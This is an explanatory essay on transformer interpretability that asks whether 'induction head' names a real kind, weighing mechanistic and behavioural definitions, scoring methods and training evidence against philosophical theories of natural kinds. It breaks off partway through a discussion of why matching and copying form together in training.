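# Is "induction head" a natural kind or a label for any attention head that fits the definition?

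## Attention heads and natural kinds

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most language models since. When text repeats itself, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word or word-fragment and makes the model more likely to predict whatever came next that time. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic coined the term in 2021 for a mechanism they had traced through very small models. A 2022 definition leaves out the mechanism and counts any component that behaves the right way on a test, so researchers can look for induction heads in any model. They have since applied the name to components that fit only in part. This raises the question of whether all these components have anything in common beyond the name. Philosophers of science would ask whether "induction head" picks out a natural kind, a grouping that exists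 whether or not anyone has noticed it, or is only a convenient label.

### How an attention head works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a program called a tokenizer. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. A preceding space can also change how a word is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which can be one token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in this case) a score called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

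Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no processing itself. A later layer can use anything an earlier layer has added, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Each attention layer contains several, which work in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. At a given position a head spreads a fixed amount of attention over that position and the ones before it. It then takes a mixture of information from those places, in proportion to the attention each received, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. If xⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j,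 the head's output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The matrix W_V selects what the head reads from the source, and W_O fixes how it writes this at the destination. Together they make up the OV circuit, which settles what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The attention shares come from two other matrices:

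Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ (xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

In an attention head, the matrix W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a "query", and W_K turns the vector at each position the head can attend to into a "key". The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets, with softmax scaling the shares so that they sum to one. Together, W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends.

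Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the two circuits are separate, a single head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", but its output depends only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" after either word.

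In the sentence "Mr Dursley sat down, and Mrs Dursley left", a tokenizer might split the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "D", the model can infer from grammar that a surname is likely, but it needs the earlier text, where "urs" followed "D", to predict which one. A head can help if its QK circuit directs attention from the second "D" to the earlier "urs" and its OV circuit raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. The same head can then raise the probability of "ley" after "urs". This is the induction pattern, written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage and colleagues observed heads in a two-layer model completing it on the pieces of "Dursley" and "Potters" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Attending to the token just after the match requires a more complex mechanism than finding the match, and definitions of an induction head differ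 over whether that mechanism matters.

Researchers ablate a head to find out whether it contributes anything. In the simplest version, they replace its output with zeros, run the model again, and compare the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that came next. If the loss goes up, the head was helping. Removing a head is easy because the outputs of heads add together, but interpreting the result is harder. Two heads may do the same job, in which case removing either one changes little. Later heads may also depend on the missing head's output, in which case some of the effect is indirect. An ablation result therefore holds for a head in one model on one body of text, and we need further evidence to apply it to other heads of the same name.

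### What philosophers mean by a natural kind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows divisions in nature rather than what people want or do. All samples of zinc form a natural grouping, while Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar do not. German-made cars fall in between, because the grouping is far from arbitrary but reflects what people care about.

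Natural kinds can include man-made things, because "natural" describes the grouping rather than its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* counts elements made only in the laboratory among the candidates. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi finds the phrase "natural kinds" misleading for this reason and prefers "real kinds". In *Cognitive Kinds*, he treats artificially intelligent systems, like synthetic chemicals and genetically engineered organisms, as products of human intervention that are no less real or objective as objects of study. So the fact that engineers design and train transformers does not settle whether there are real kinds of attention head.

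People care about kinds mainly because kinds support inferences. Someone who learns that a lump of metal is gold can conclude, without testing it, that it will dissolve in mercury and resist most acids. Categories differ enormously in how much they let people infer, and Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, treats this difference as the fact that every theory of kinds has to explain. The theories below are rival explanations of it.

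**Essentialism** is the strictest view. It holds that the members of a kind share an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership and that produces the features by which people usually recognise the kind. For example, all hydrogen atoms, and no others, have exactly one proton in the nucleus, and this structure explains how hydrogen bonds and burns. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made essentialism popular again in the 1970s by arguing that something can look like a member of a kind without being one, as would a metal that resembled gold in every superficial way but lacked atomic number 79.

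Essentialism is hard to apply outside physics and chemistry. Biologists have not found traits that all and only the members of a species share, and any such trait could disappear through mutation or drift. Even water is a difficult case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a glass of water contains several ions besides H₂O molecules, and that its familiar properties come from the constantly changing interactions among them, so no single microstructure is responsible. Some essentialists therefore reserve natural kinds for the fundamental sciences. That would exclude attention heads, but it would also exclude species and cells, which is a reason to consider less demanding accounts before drawing any conclusion about attention heads.

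On **property-cluster accounts**, no single property is required for membership in a kind. Richard Boyd, who developed the best-known version in the 1980s and 1990s, held that the members of a kind share most of a set of properties, and that some mechanism makes those properties tend to occur together. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. For example, a horse with three legs is still a horse, and horses generally resemble one another because they interbreed, inherit from common ancestors and live under similar pressures.

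Multiple sclerosis is a more detailed example. Immune cells damage myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and signal to other immune cells to join them. De Canson explains in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that this process accounts for the loss of vision when the optic nerve is affected, the lesions on a brain scan, the response to drugs that dampen immunity and the worsening over time. Patients differ a good deal in which of these they have and how badly. They have the same disease because they share the mechanism, and on de Canson's view two conditions with different mechanisms are different diseases.

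In *Natural Kindness*, the philosopher Matthew Slater (2015) disagrees with Boyd's emphasis on mechanisms. He argues that a cluster of properties supports inference because it is stable, whatever makes it stable. A mechanism doesn't guarantee that stability, because mechanisms can fail. A thermostat with bad wiring is still a thermostat, but nobody should rely on it to control the temperature of a room. Nor is a mechanism necessary, since some properties stay together without one. An up quark has a certain spin, charge and mass, perhaps as a matter of basic law. A species that natural selection is slowly splitting in two may still be uniform enough, for now, for medical purposes.

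The stability Slater has in mind is what he calls cliquish. Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim are a clique if spotting the first three at the mall makes it likely that the other two are there as well. More exactly, let F be a cluster of properties P, Q, R, S and T, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be smaller groups drawn from it. F is cliquishly stable when, for many of these smaller groups, anything that has the group probably has the cluster:

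(F₁x ⇒ Fx) and (F₂x ⇒ Fx) and …

with "⇒" standing for a probable inference, and when these inferences would still have held had circumstances been somewhat different. Nothing here requires an individual to keep its properties for long. How much stability is enough depends on the science that uses the category, and Slater accepts that this leads to pluralism: a grouping may count as a kind for one field and not for another.

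Khalidi's "simple causal theory" falls between essentialism and Boyd's account. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties or sets of properties that are systematically causally connected with many others. He disagrees with the essentialists in allowing that these properties can form a loose cluster, can be functional or relational as well as intrinsic, can lie above the level of microstructure, and can occur together in the actual world without doing so in every possible world. He also rejects the requirement, on a strict reading of Boyd, that there be a mechanism or equilibrium. He does require causal connections, whereas Slater would accept a stable pattern with no known explanation. Khalidi holds that human interests determine which causal structures people study but do not change the structures.

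**Conventionalists** hold that a kind exists only because people think in terms of it, and that some categories work better than others because they suit human purposes. The weaker form of the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Locke, holds that there may be natural divisions but our categories probably don't match them. The stronger form holds that there are no natural divisions.

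Chakravartty shows that a conventionalist about a category can still be a realist about its members' properties, causes and mechanisms, so conventionalism does not mean that anything goes. He argues that most recent accounts presented as realist have in fact become conventionalist, because they define a kind partly by how well it serves human inference. If he is right, Slater's view is close to a sensible conventionalist's. In the case of transformers, a researcher can believe that a particular head really does attend to one place and copy from it, and that ablating it does harm, while denying that "induction head" names anything beyond the individual heads that researchers have chosen to group together.

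### One function, several mechanisms

Functional kinds are categories that group things by what they do. Pain is the example philosophers have argued about most. Humans, squids and snakes plausibly all feel pain, yet their nervous systems are built very differently. If so, pain is multiply realised, meaning that different physical states carry out the same function in different creatures.

Some philosophers think this counts against pain as a natural kind. Described physically, pain is one state in humans, another in squids and a third in snakes, and what scientists learn about one of these states need not hold for the others. Other philosophers point out that psychologists regularly use pain to explain behaviour. They conclude either that creatures that feel pain share more of the relevant underlying properties than it seems, or that a kind can be real without a common physical basis. Khalidi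 accepts functional properties, so he can draw the second conclusion. Anyone who sorts kinds strictly by mechanism has to split pain into several kinds.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also describes single brain regions that take part in many different functions, so naming a region after one of them gives a poor idea of what it does. An attention head that completes the induction pattern might likewise do something else on most inputs, and heads with the same behaviour might produce it through different mechanisms.

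### What a proposed kind has to show

Although these accounts differ, a researcher who proposes a new kind has to answer much the same questions under each. The most basic is whether the kind's properties recur together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of things that are both round and green, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls but have nothing else in common. For attention heads, whether the properties recur together is an empirical question. The QK and OV circuits use separate matrices, so a head that attends to the right place doesn't have to copy what is there. If heads that attend to the right place nearly always copy as well, that is a discovery about trained models.

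It then matters whether something explains the pattern, because a pattern can arise by luck. In an example Slater borrows from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, a roulette wheel comes up red fifty times in a row, and someone who knows the wheel is fair still has no reason to bet on red. A shared mechanism would rule out such luck, but it brings a difficulty that Carl Craver raised against Boyd. Someone has to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and any answer seems to rely on a further classification, of mechanisms or of their parts. Craver thought this decision depends partly on human perspective. Two heads that find their target by slightly different wiring could count as one mechanism with variations or as two mechanisms, depending on how finely the researcher describes them.

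A kind should also support predictions beyond the features used to pick out its members. "Fever of unknown origin" does not. As de Canson notes, doctors apply it to patients who share only a symptom, so the diagnosis adds nothing to what they already knew. Psychologists have the same problem when they define a trait by the test for it. If intelligence is whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot be wrong, but nobody can learn much from a score until it is found to predict something that was not on the test. The 2022 definition of an induction head may have the same problem, since it also defines its object by a test.

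A final question is whether researchers found the boundary around induction heads or drew it themselves. Chlorine has seventeen protons and argon eighteen, and no atom lies between them. Essentialists expect gaps like this between natural kinds, and they take a smooth transition as a sign that people drew the line. Cluster theorists accept vague boundaries as long as there is real clustering on either side. Even a boundary that people chose can be informative. Societies decide by convention who counts as married, and in many of them unmarried men still differ from married men in life expectancy and political views. A cut-off score might therefore pick out heads worth studying together even if the scores run smoothly from low to high.

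## The two definitions of an induction head

The 2021 definition identifies an induction head by its wiring, as the second of two heads that carry out the induction pattern together. The 2022 definition identifies it by its behaviour on repeated random tokens.

### Wiring: a pair of heads

A head in the first layer of a transformer cannot complete the induction pattern for arbitrary tokens. Its attention from one position to another depends on the tokens at those two positions and perhaps on the distance between them. In the Dursley sentence, such a head at the second "D" could favour "urs" only if the model had learned in training that "urs" often follows "D". It could not favour "urs" because it followed "D" earlier in this text, since the vector at "urs" doesn't yet contain information about the token before it.

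Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models get round this with a pair of heads, one in each layer. These were attention-only models. They lacked the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers that alternate with attention layers in an ordinary transformer and process each position separately. The pair works as follows:

1. At "urs", a head in the first layer attends one position back, to "D", and adds a record of "D" to the residual stream at "urs". It does the same at every other position, which is why researchers call it a previous-token head.
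2. The vector at "urs" now holds two pieces of information: this token is "urs", and the token before it was "D". The induction head sits in the second layer, and its matrix W_K reads the record of the preceding token. Its key at "urs" therefore represents "D".
3. At the second "D", the induction head's matrix W_Q turns the current token into a query that also represents "D". Query and key match, so the head attends to "urs".
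4. The head's OV circuit reads the token at that position and raises the logit of "urs".

The head attends to "urs" entirely because of what came before it. The token "urs" itself matters only in the last step, when the head copies it. If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, so the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

Step 2 is an example of K-composition, in which a later head computes its keys from what an earlier head wrote. Heads can also compose through their queries (Q-composition) or the information they pass on (V-composition), but Elhage and colleagues saw no significant sign of either in the model they examined. Only the second head of the pair is called an "induction head", although it could not find its target without the first.

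Elhage and colleagues write the essential part of the induction head's QK circuit as

Id ⊗ Aʰ⁻¹ ⊗ W

The tensor product ⊗ joins the three factors into one operation. The first factor, Id, describes how information moves on the query side. It is the identity, which moves nothing, so the query comes from the current token itself. The second, Aʰ⁻¹, describes how information moves on the key side. It is the attention pattern of the previous-token head (h−1 is a label for that head), and it shifts information about each token one position forward before the induction head forms its keys. The third, W, describes how the head compares the query and key sides, and it gives a high value when the two tokens are the same.

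The effect is easier to see for a single pair of positions. Let tᵢ be a vector with a one for the token at position i and a zero for every other token in the vocabulary. The term then adds

tᵢᵀ W (Σₖ Aʰ⁻¹ⱼₖ tₖ)

to the score that decides how much position i attends to position j. If the previous-token head always attends exactly one position back, the sum reduces to the token at position j−1, and the expression becomes

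tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁

So W is a table with a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible preceding token, and an induction head needs large entries where row and column stand for the same token. The table is the product of four matrices:

W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

From right to left, W_E turns the preceding token into a vector, the previous-token head's W_OV moves that vector forward one position, and the induction head's W_QK compares it with the current token's vector, which the other W_E produces.

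A table with 50,000 tokens on each side has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of W means, roughly, that some mixture of tokens matches itself. In the corresponding table for the OV circuit, it means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits, which is a form of copying. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables.

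This evidence carries some risk of circularity, because Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads by their unusually strong K-composition. They reply that strong K-composition need not be positive, and that their selection method did not require the OV circuits to be positive either. A matrix can also have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy, so they treat the eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof.

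They also had to correct their first account of how the heads compose, because a bug in their code had hidden some of the composition. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits their description of the pair as the minimal way to build an induction head. A head with access to more of the preceding text can match a longer stretch, for example by finding an earlier [A][B] when the current text has just repeated both.

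An experiment by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the paper that introduced the behavioural definition, shows how much depends on the shifted key. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at every position with the key from the position before:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. With the shift built in, one layer should be enough to form an induction head. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and never get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. A one-layer model with blended keys did get better at this, and two-layer models with blended keys improved earlier in training than ordinary two-layer models. A head that relies on the blend would do what an induction head does without being paired with a previous-token head.

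Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how closely heads in two-layer attention-only models follow the two-step description, and reported the result in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the difference in loss caused by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token recovered only about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 per cent, which left about a quarter unexplained even in a model this small.

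### Behaviour: a test on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues admit that the first paper was vague about what counted as an induction head. They had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and named the heads in that cluster. Such a cluster is close to what a property-cluster theorist means by a kind, but the description was not precise enough for their next project.

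"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. The paper measures this ability as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from the extra context. The argument covers models of many sizes, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, so it required a way to identify induction heads in all of them.

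They could not do this from the weights. In a two-layer attention-only model, a researcher can multiply out the matrices and write the whole QK circuit as a sum of a few terms like the one above. Every further layer adds more terms. MLP layers are a worse problem because they apply a non-linear function to their inputs, so nobody can simply multiply through them. Olsson and colleagues say they were unable to reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. They compare their alternative to how a neuroscientist learns about part of the brain by watching it develop or studying patients with injuries to it, without a complete account of its cells.

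They therefore defined an induction head as one that has two properties on a sequence of random tokens that repeats:

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that came next after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum describes this with the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. When the model reads the second [A], an induction head attends to the earlier [B] and raises the logit of [B] as the next token. His version is safer to use than the paper's sentence on prefix matching. Since a correction in September 2022, that sentence has referred to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which literally means the token before the earlier [A]. The explanation right after it makes clear that the intended token is the one after the earlier [A].

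The definition also allows a head to match several recent tokens instead of only the current one, because Olsson and colleagues often saw heads doing this. It doesn't mention a previous-token head, K-composition or any other part of the wiring. Olsson and colleagues first chose a narrow test of copying, then set out to show that the heads it identifies match the mechanism in small models and also perform more general functions in large ones.

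They chose random tokens to rule out a simpler explanation. In ordinary text, a head can attend to the right token without finding a repetition. It might attend from "Mr" to an earlier "Dursley" because surnames often follow "Mr", and copy the name from there. Elhage and colleagues had found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which attend to tokens that could plausibly come next and raise their probability. In a novel, these heads would often look like induction heads. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible successor than any other, so the repetition is the only useful clue.

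Elhage and colleagues had already used a similar test in 2021. They showed their two-layer model a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads attended where their theory about wiring predicted. They thought this was probably the hardest test available, because the model had seen nothing like it in training. They treated the result as evidence for the theory, whereas the 2022 paper defined induction heads as the heads that pass the test.

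### How researchers score a head

Few heads fully meet or fully fail the definition. Olsson and colleagues score each head separately on each property, averaging over ten random examples, and describe their measurements as a continuum in which some heads clearly do much better than chance.

To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start-of-sequence token at the front. The score is the average attention the head gives, from each token in a later repeat, to the positions an induction head should attend to in the earlier ones. The start token matters because induction heads attend to it when they find no match. They found that without it, some heads that matched prefixes in real text scored unusually low.

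The copying score uses 25 random tokens that do not repeat. Olsson and colleagues take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and convert it into logits as if no later layer existed. They subtract the average logit and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the tokens whose logits the head has raised. They then compare the increase for the attended token with the increase for all the tokens in the sample, and rescale the result to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token. They note that they forgot to include a start token in this test.

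The same head can score high on one measure and low on the other. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that Olsson and colleagues count as an induction head scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying, and another scored 0.75 and 0.89. The definition includes no minimum for either score, so researchers have to choose their own cutoffs.

A head with a low copying score may still have a large influence on the prediction. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) use a similar measure, logit attribution, and point out that it misses anything the head contributes through later layers. The model as a whole can still get the answer wrong when one head has a high score. Aoyama and colleagues separately measured how often the model's top prediction was the correct token. In the training run they show, this accuracy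 rose slightly later than the best head's scores.

Many studies now rely mainly on prefix matching. Aoyama and colleagues report it in their main results because it correlates highly with logit attribution. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) call it the "induction score" and use it alone to decide which heads to ablate. Prefix matching alone can include heads that the full definition excludes, since Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores.

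Bajaj and colleagues give the score as a formula for a sequence of N tokens that appears twice. The first copy fills positions 1 to N and the second fills positions N+1 to 2N. If a(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the score is

I = 1/(N−1) · Σ a(i, i−N+1), summed over i from N+1 to 2N−1

For a token at position i in the second copy, its earlier copy is at i−N, and the token that followed that copy is at i−N+1. The formula averages the attention from i to i−N+1 over every token in the second copy except the last, so it has N−1 terms.

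Suppose N is 4 and the sequence is "cup red tin sky cup red tin sky". At position 5, "cup" appears for the second time, and an induction head should attend to "red" at position 2. From position 6 it should attend to "tin" at position 3, and from position 7 to "sky" at position 4. The table compares three heads by the attention they give to these targets. The first behaves much like an induction head. The second attends entirely to the earlier copy of the current token, such as from the second "cup" to the first. The third spreads its attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones.

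| Current position | Target | Induction-like head | Same-token head | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1/7 |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0** | **about 0.17** |

The same-token head detects the repetition perfectly but scores zero because it attends one position too early. The uniform head detects nothing but scores 0.17, entirely because the sequence is short. Uniform attention scores only about 0.014 at N = 50 and about 0.0007 at N = 1,000, the length Bajaj and colleagues use. A score of 0.1 would therefore be lower than the uniform score in the four-token example, but about seven times the uniform score at N = 50 and well over a hundred times at N = 1,000.

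This matters because studies use different lengths. Aoyama and colleagues normally use 50 tokens, the default in the TransformerLens software library, but they also train models that can read as few as four tokens at once. For those models the sequence can be only two tokens long. Their version of the formula includes the final token and divides by N, so uniform attention scores (1/3 + 1/4)/2, or about 0.29. They conclude that models limited to 16 tokens or fewer form no induction heads, but to do so they first have to work out what random attention would score.

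### What each definition leaves open

The mechanistic definition is of little use for studying large models. Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021 that large models form many induction heads, built mainly by K-composition with a previous-token head, but their analysis covers only small attention-only models. The 2022 paper could not carry out the same analysis in models with MLP layers, so it turned to behaviour. The 2021 account is therefore a hypothesis about the wiring of a high-scoring head deep inside a large model.

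It is also unclear how far a head can depart from the minimal pair and still meet the definition. Elhage and colleagues used the name for heads with more complicated wiring, such as those that match several preceding tokens. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads*, written after six months of interpretability work at Redwood Research, reserves "mechanistic induction head" for the strict two-head version. Its author accepts that the pair is probably the best short description of the heads in the two-layer model. But these heads use many more paths than the description includes, and the author doesn't know whether the description is mostly true with some details missing or covers only a small part of what they do.

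The behavioural definition, by contrast, leaves out mechanism, because a head's scores measure where it attends and what it copies but not how it finds its target. In their small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could compare the scores with the heads' weights. For each head in the second layer or later, they computed the matrix W that it formed with every earlier head. They then combined these matrices, giving more weight to earlier heads that attended mostly to the previous token, and summed the eigenvalues of the result. These sums correlated well with the prefix-matching scores, which is good evidence that the two definitions pick out much the same heads in those models. The correlation cannot show that they do so in other models, and Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2. The behavioural definition also doesn't specify what a head does on ordinary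 text, because the test uses text with no pattern except repetition.

The same essay notes that a mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one. The wiring, if it works as described, produces the behaviour. A behavioural induction head is not necessarily a mechanistic one, although later writers have often written as if it were. If a head in the twenty-eighth layer of a large model scores 0.9 for prefix matching and copies what it attends to, it is an induction head by the 2022 definition. To find out whether it also meets the 2021 definition, a researcher would have to trace what its keys read and which earlier heads wrote that information.

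## The case that induction heads are one real kind

Olsson and colleagues admit that the name "induction head" first referred to a loosely described cluster of behaviours and mechanisms. Someone who thinks that induction heads are one real kind can take "cluster" literally, because neither Boyd nor Slater requires every member of a kind to have every property in its cluster. The case therefore needs evidence that a head's wiring, behaviour, time of formation in training and effect on the model's predictions go together when they did not have to, but it doesn't need a single definition that fits every head. The case is stronger if something explains why these properties go together, and if researchers can use the category to predict something new.

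### Matching and copying in the same head

The earliest evidence of clustering is an eigenvalue test from 2021. Elhage and colleagues found strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head in their two-layer model, both in the table for matching tokens and in the table for copying them. The architecture doesn't require these two properties to occur together. A head could find the right token and then lower its logit, or it could copy without looking for a repetition, as the copying heads in one-layer models do.

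Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads by their strong K-composition, but the formula they used to measure it bears out their reply that the result is not circular. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the strength of K-composition is

‖W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾‖ / (‖W_QK⁽²⁾‖ · ‖W_OV⁽¹⁾‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. If every entry of W_OV⁽¹⁾ changed sign, this number would stay the same, but every positive eigenvalue in the matching table would become negative. Choosing heads by this measure therefore cannot favour positive eigenvalues. The later head's OV circuit doesn't appear in the formula at all, so the finding that these heads also copy is independent of how Elhage and colleagues chose them. A more serious limitation is that the test covers the induction heads of a single small model.

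Other researchers have found similar heads in other models. In the comments published with the 2022 paper, Scherlis reports that induction heads appeared reliably in Redwood Research's own two-layer models. Lieberum applied the behavioural test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families, and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. When he gave the largest GPT-2 model a passage with a repeated paragraph, one head attended from almost every token in the repetition to the token that had followed it the first time. His result shows that the behaviour recurs, but he did not trace the circuit that produces it. Olsson and colleagues explain why recurrence matters by borrowing a comparison with anatomy. If every species had a completely unrelated anatomy, there would be little point in studying more than a few of them.

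### A narrow window in training

Members of a species resemble one another partly because they have a common origin. Induction heads in different models have no common ancestor, but they might form in the same way. To find out, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through one training run each. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without, and the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each over about 10 billion tokens. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, taken at increasing intervals. The researchers scored the heads for prefix matching at each snapshot and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

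In models with more than one layer, prefix matching and in-context learning both rose abruptly in the same early window of training, which Olsson and colleagues call a phase change. They put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss, to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Over 75 per cent of the final in-context learning formed in this window.

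The change is large enough to show up as a bump in the loss curve, which averages over many thousands of tokens. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions from before and after the window on the first paragraph of the Harry Potter book. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The later model was better at finishing "Dursleys", which the paragraph repeats several times, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" both times until then, so the later model predicted "Dursley" again. This error is more informative than the improvements because many mechanisms could make a model better at using context, but one that copies whatever followed a token last time would also make exactly this mistake. However, this is a single paragraph, which Olsson and colleagues present as an illustration.

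The timing is weaker evidence for the large models than for the small ones. Snapshots of the large models were saved each time the number of training steps doubled, and the window is about one doubling long, so only one or two snapshots of each model fall inside it. Two changes could happen a billion tokens apart and still look simultaneous. The small models have enough snapshots, but their learning rate was increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their window. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order. But Olsson and colleagues found the same change in small models trained only on books, so it doesn't depend on one dataset.

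### Changing the keys and removing the heads

Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened, using blended keys (a "smeared-key architecture") to test two explanations. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are one of several major sources, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

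The results matched what one would expect if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues present them only for models with one or two layers, and they rate the experiment as medium evidence about small models and weak evidence about large ones. It still adds something to the case for a kind, because it shows the causal connection that Khalidi requires as well as a correlation. They changed one feature of the architecture that matters to the 2021 mechanism, and the timing of in-context learning changed with it.

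More direct evidence comes from removing heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their models at different points in training. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the beginning of the phase change to the end of training. Most other heads raised the in-context learning score when ablated, probably because the model can predict some tokens either from context or in other ways, and context makes more of a difference when an ablation damages the other ways.

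The researchers had picked out the induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, but the ablations measured the heads' effect on real text. So in these models, a researcher who knows that a head is an induction head can infer something that is not part of the definition. Olsson and colleagues could not explain two exceptions. In a six-layer model with MLP layers, ablating one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on in-context learning. In a six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. A cluster theorist can accept a few exceptions, but an essentialist would need to show that these heads differ from the others in some underlying way.

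Ablations are also harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. An MLP layer might use the output of two heads but work reasonably well with one, so each head would look unimportant when removed alone. Removing a head can also disrupt an MLP layer that never needed the head's information. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat the ablations as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in these models.

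### Why the parts form together

Nothing so far explains why matching and copying should end up in the same head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using two-layer attention-only models trained on an artificial task. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of the two characters. The model has to give the label that followed that character earlier. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model can't memorise them and has to complete the induction pattern. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a while, because the model was guessing between the two labels, and then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

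To find out why the improvement was abrupt, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They supplied the correct result of one part of the computation from the beginning of training, so that the model had to learn only the other parts. When they supplied everything needed for matching, the model learned to copy smoothly, with no sudden change. When they supplied the first layer's work and the copying, it learned to match almost as smoothly. When they supplied only the first layer's work, the sudden change remained, but it took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. They concluded that three parts interact to produce it:

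- the first layer records the previous token at each position;
- the induction head matches its query to the right key;
- the induction head copies the label to the output.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a toy model that multiplies three vectors together. Single numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a, b and c stand for how well the model has learned each part, its output is the product abc, and the correct output is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², training changes a at a rate proportional to

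(1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01, so they change very slowly at first. Once each reaches 0.5, the rate is about 0.22, more than twenty times as fast. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 1 − a, so a changes fastest at the beginning and slows as it approaches its target, with no initial plateau.

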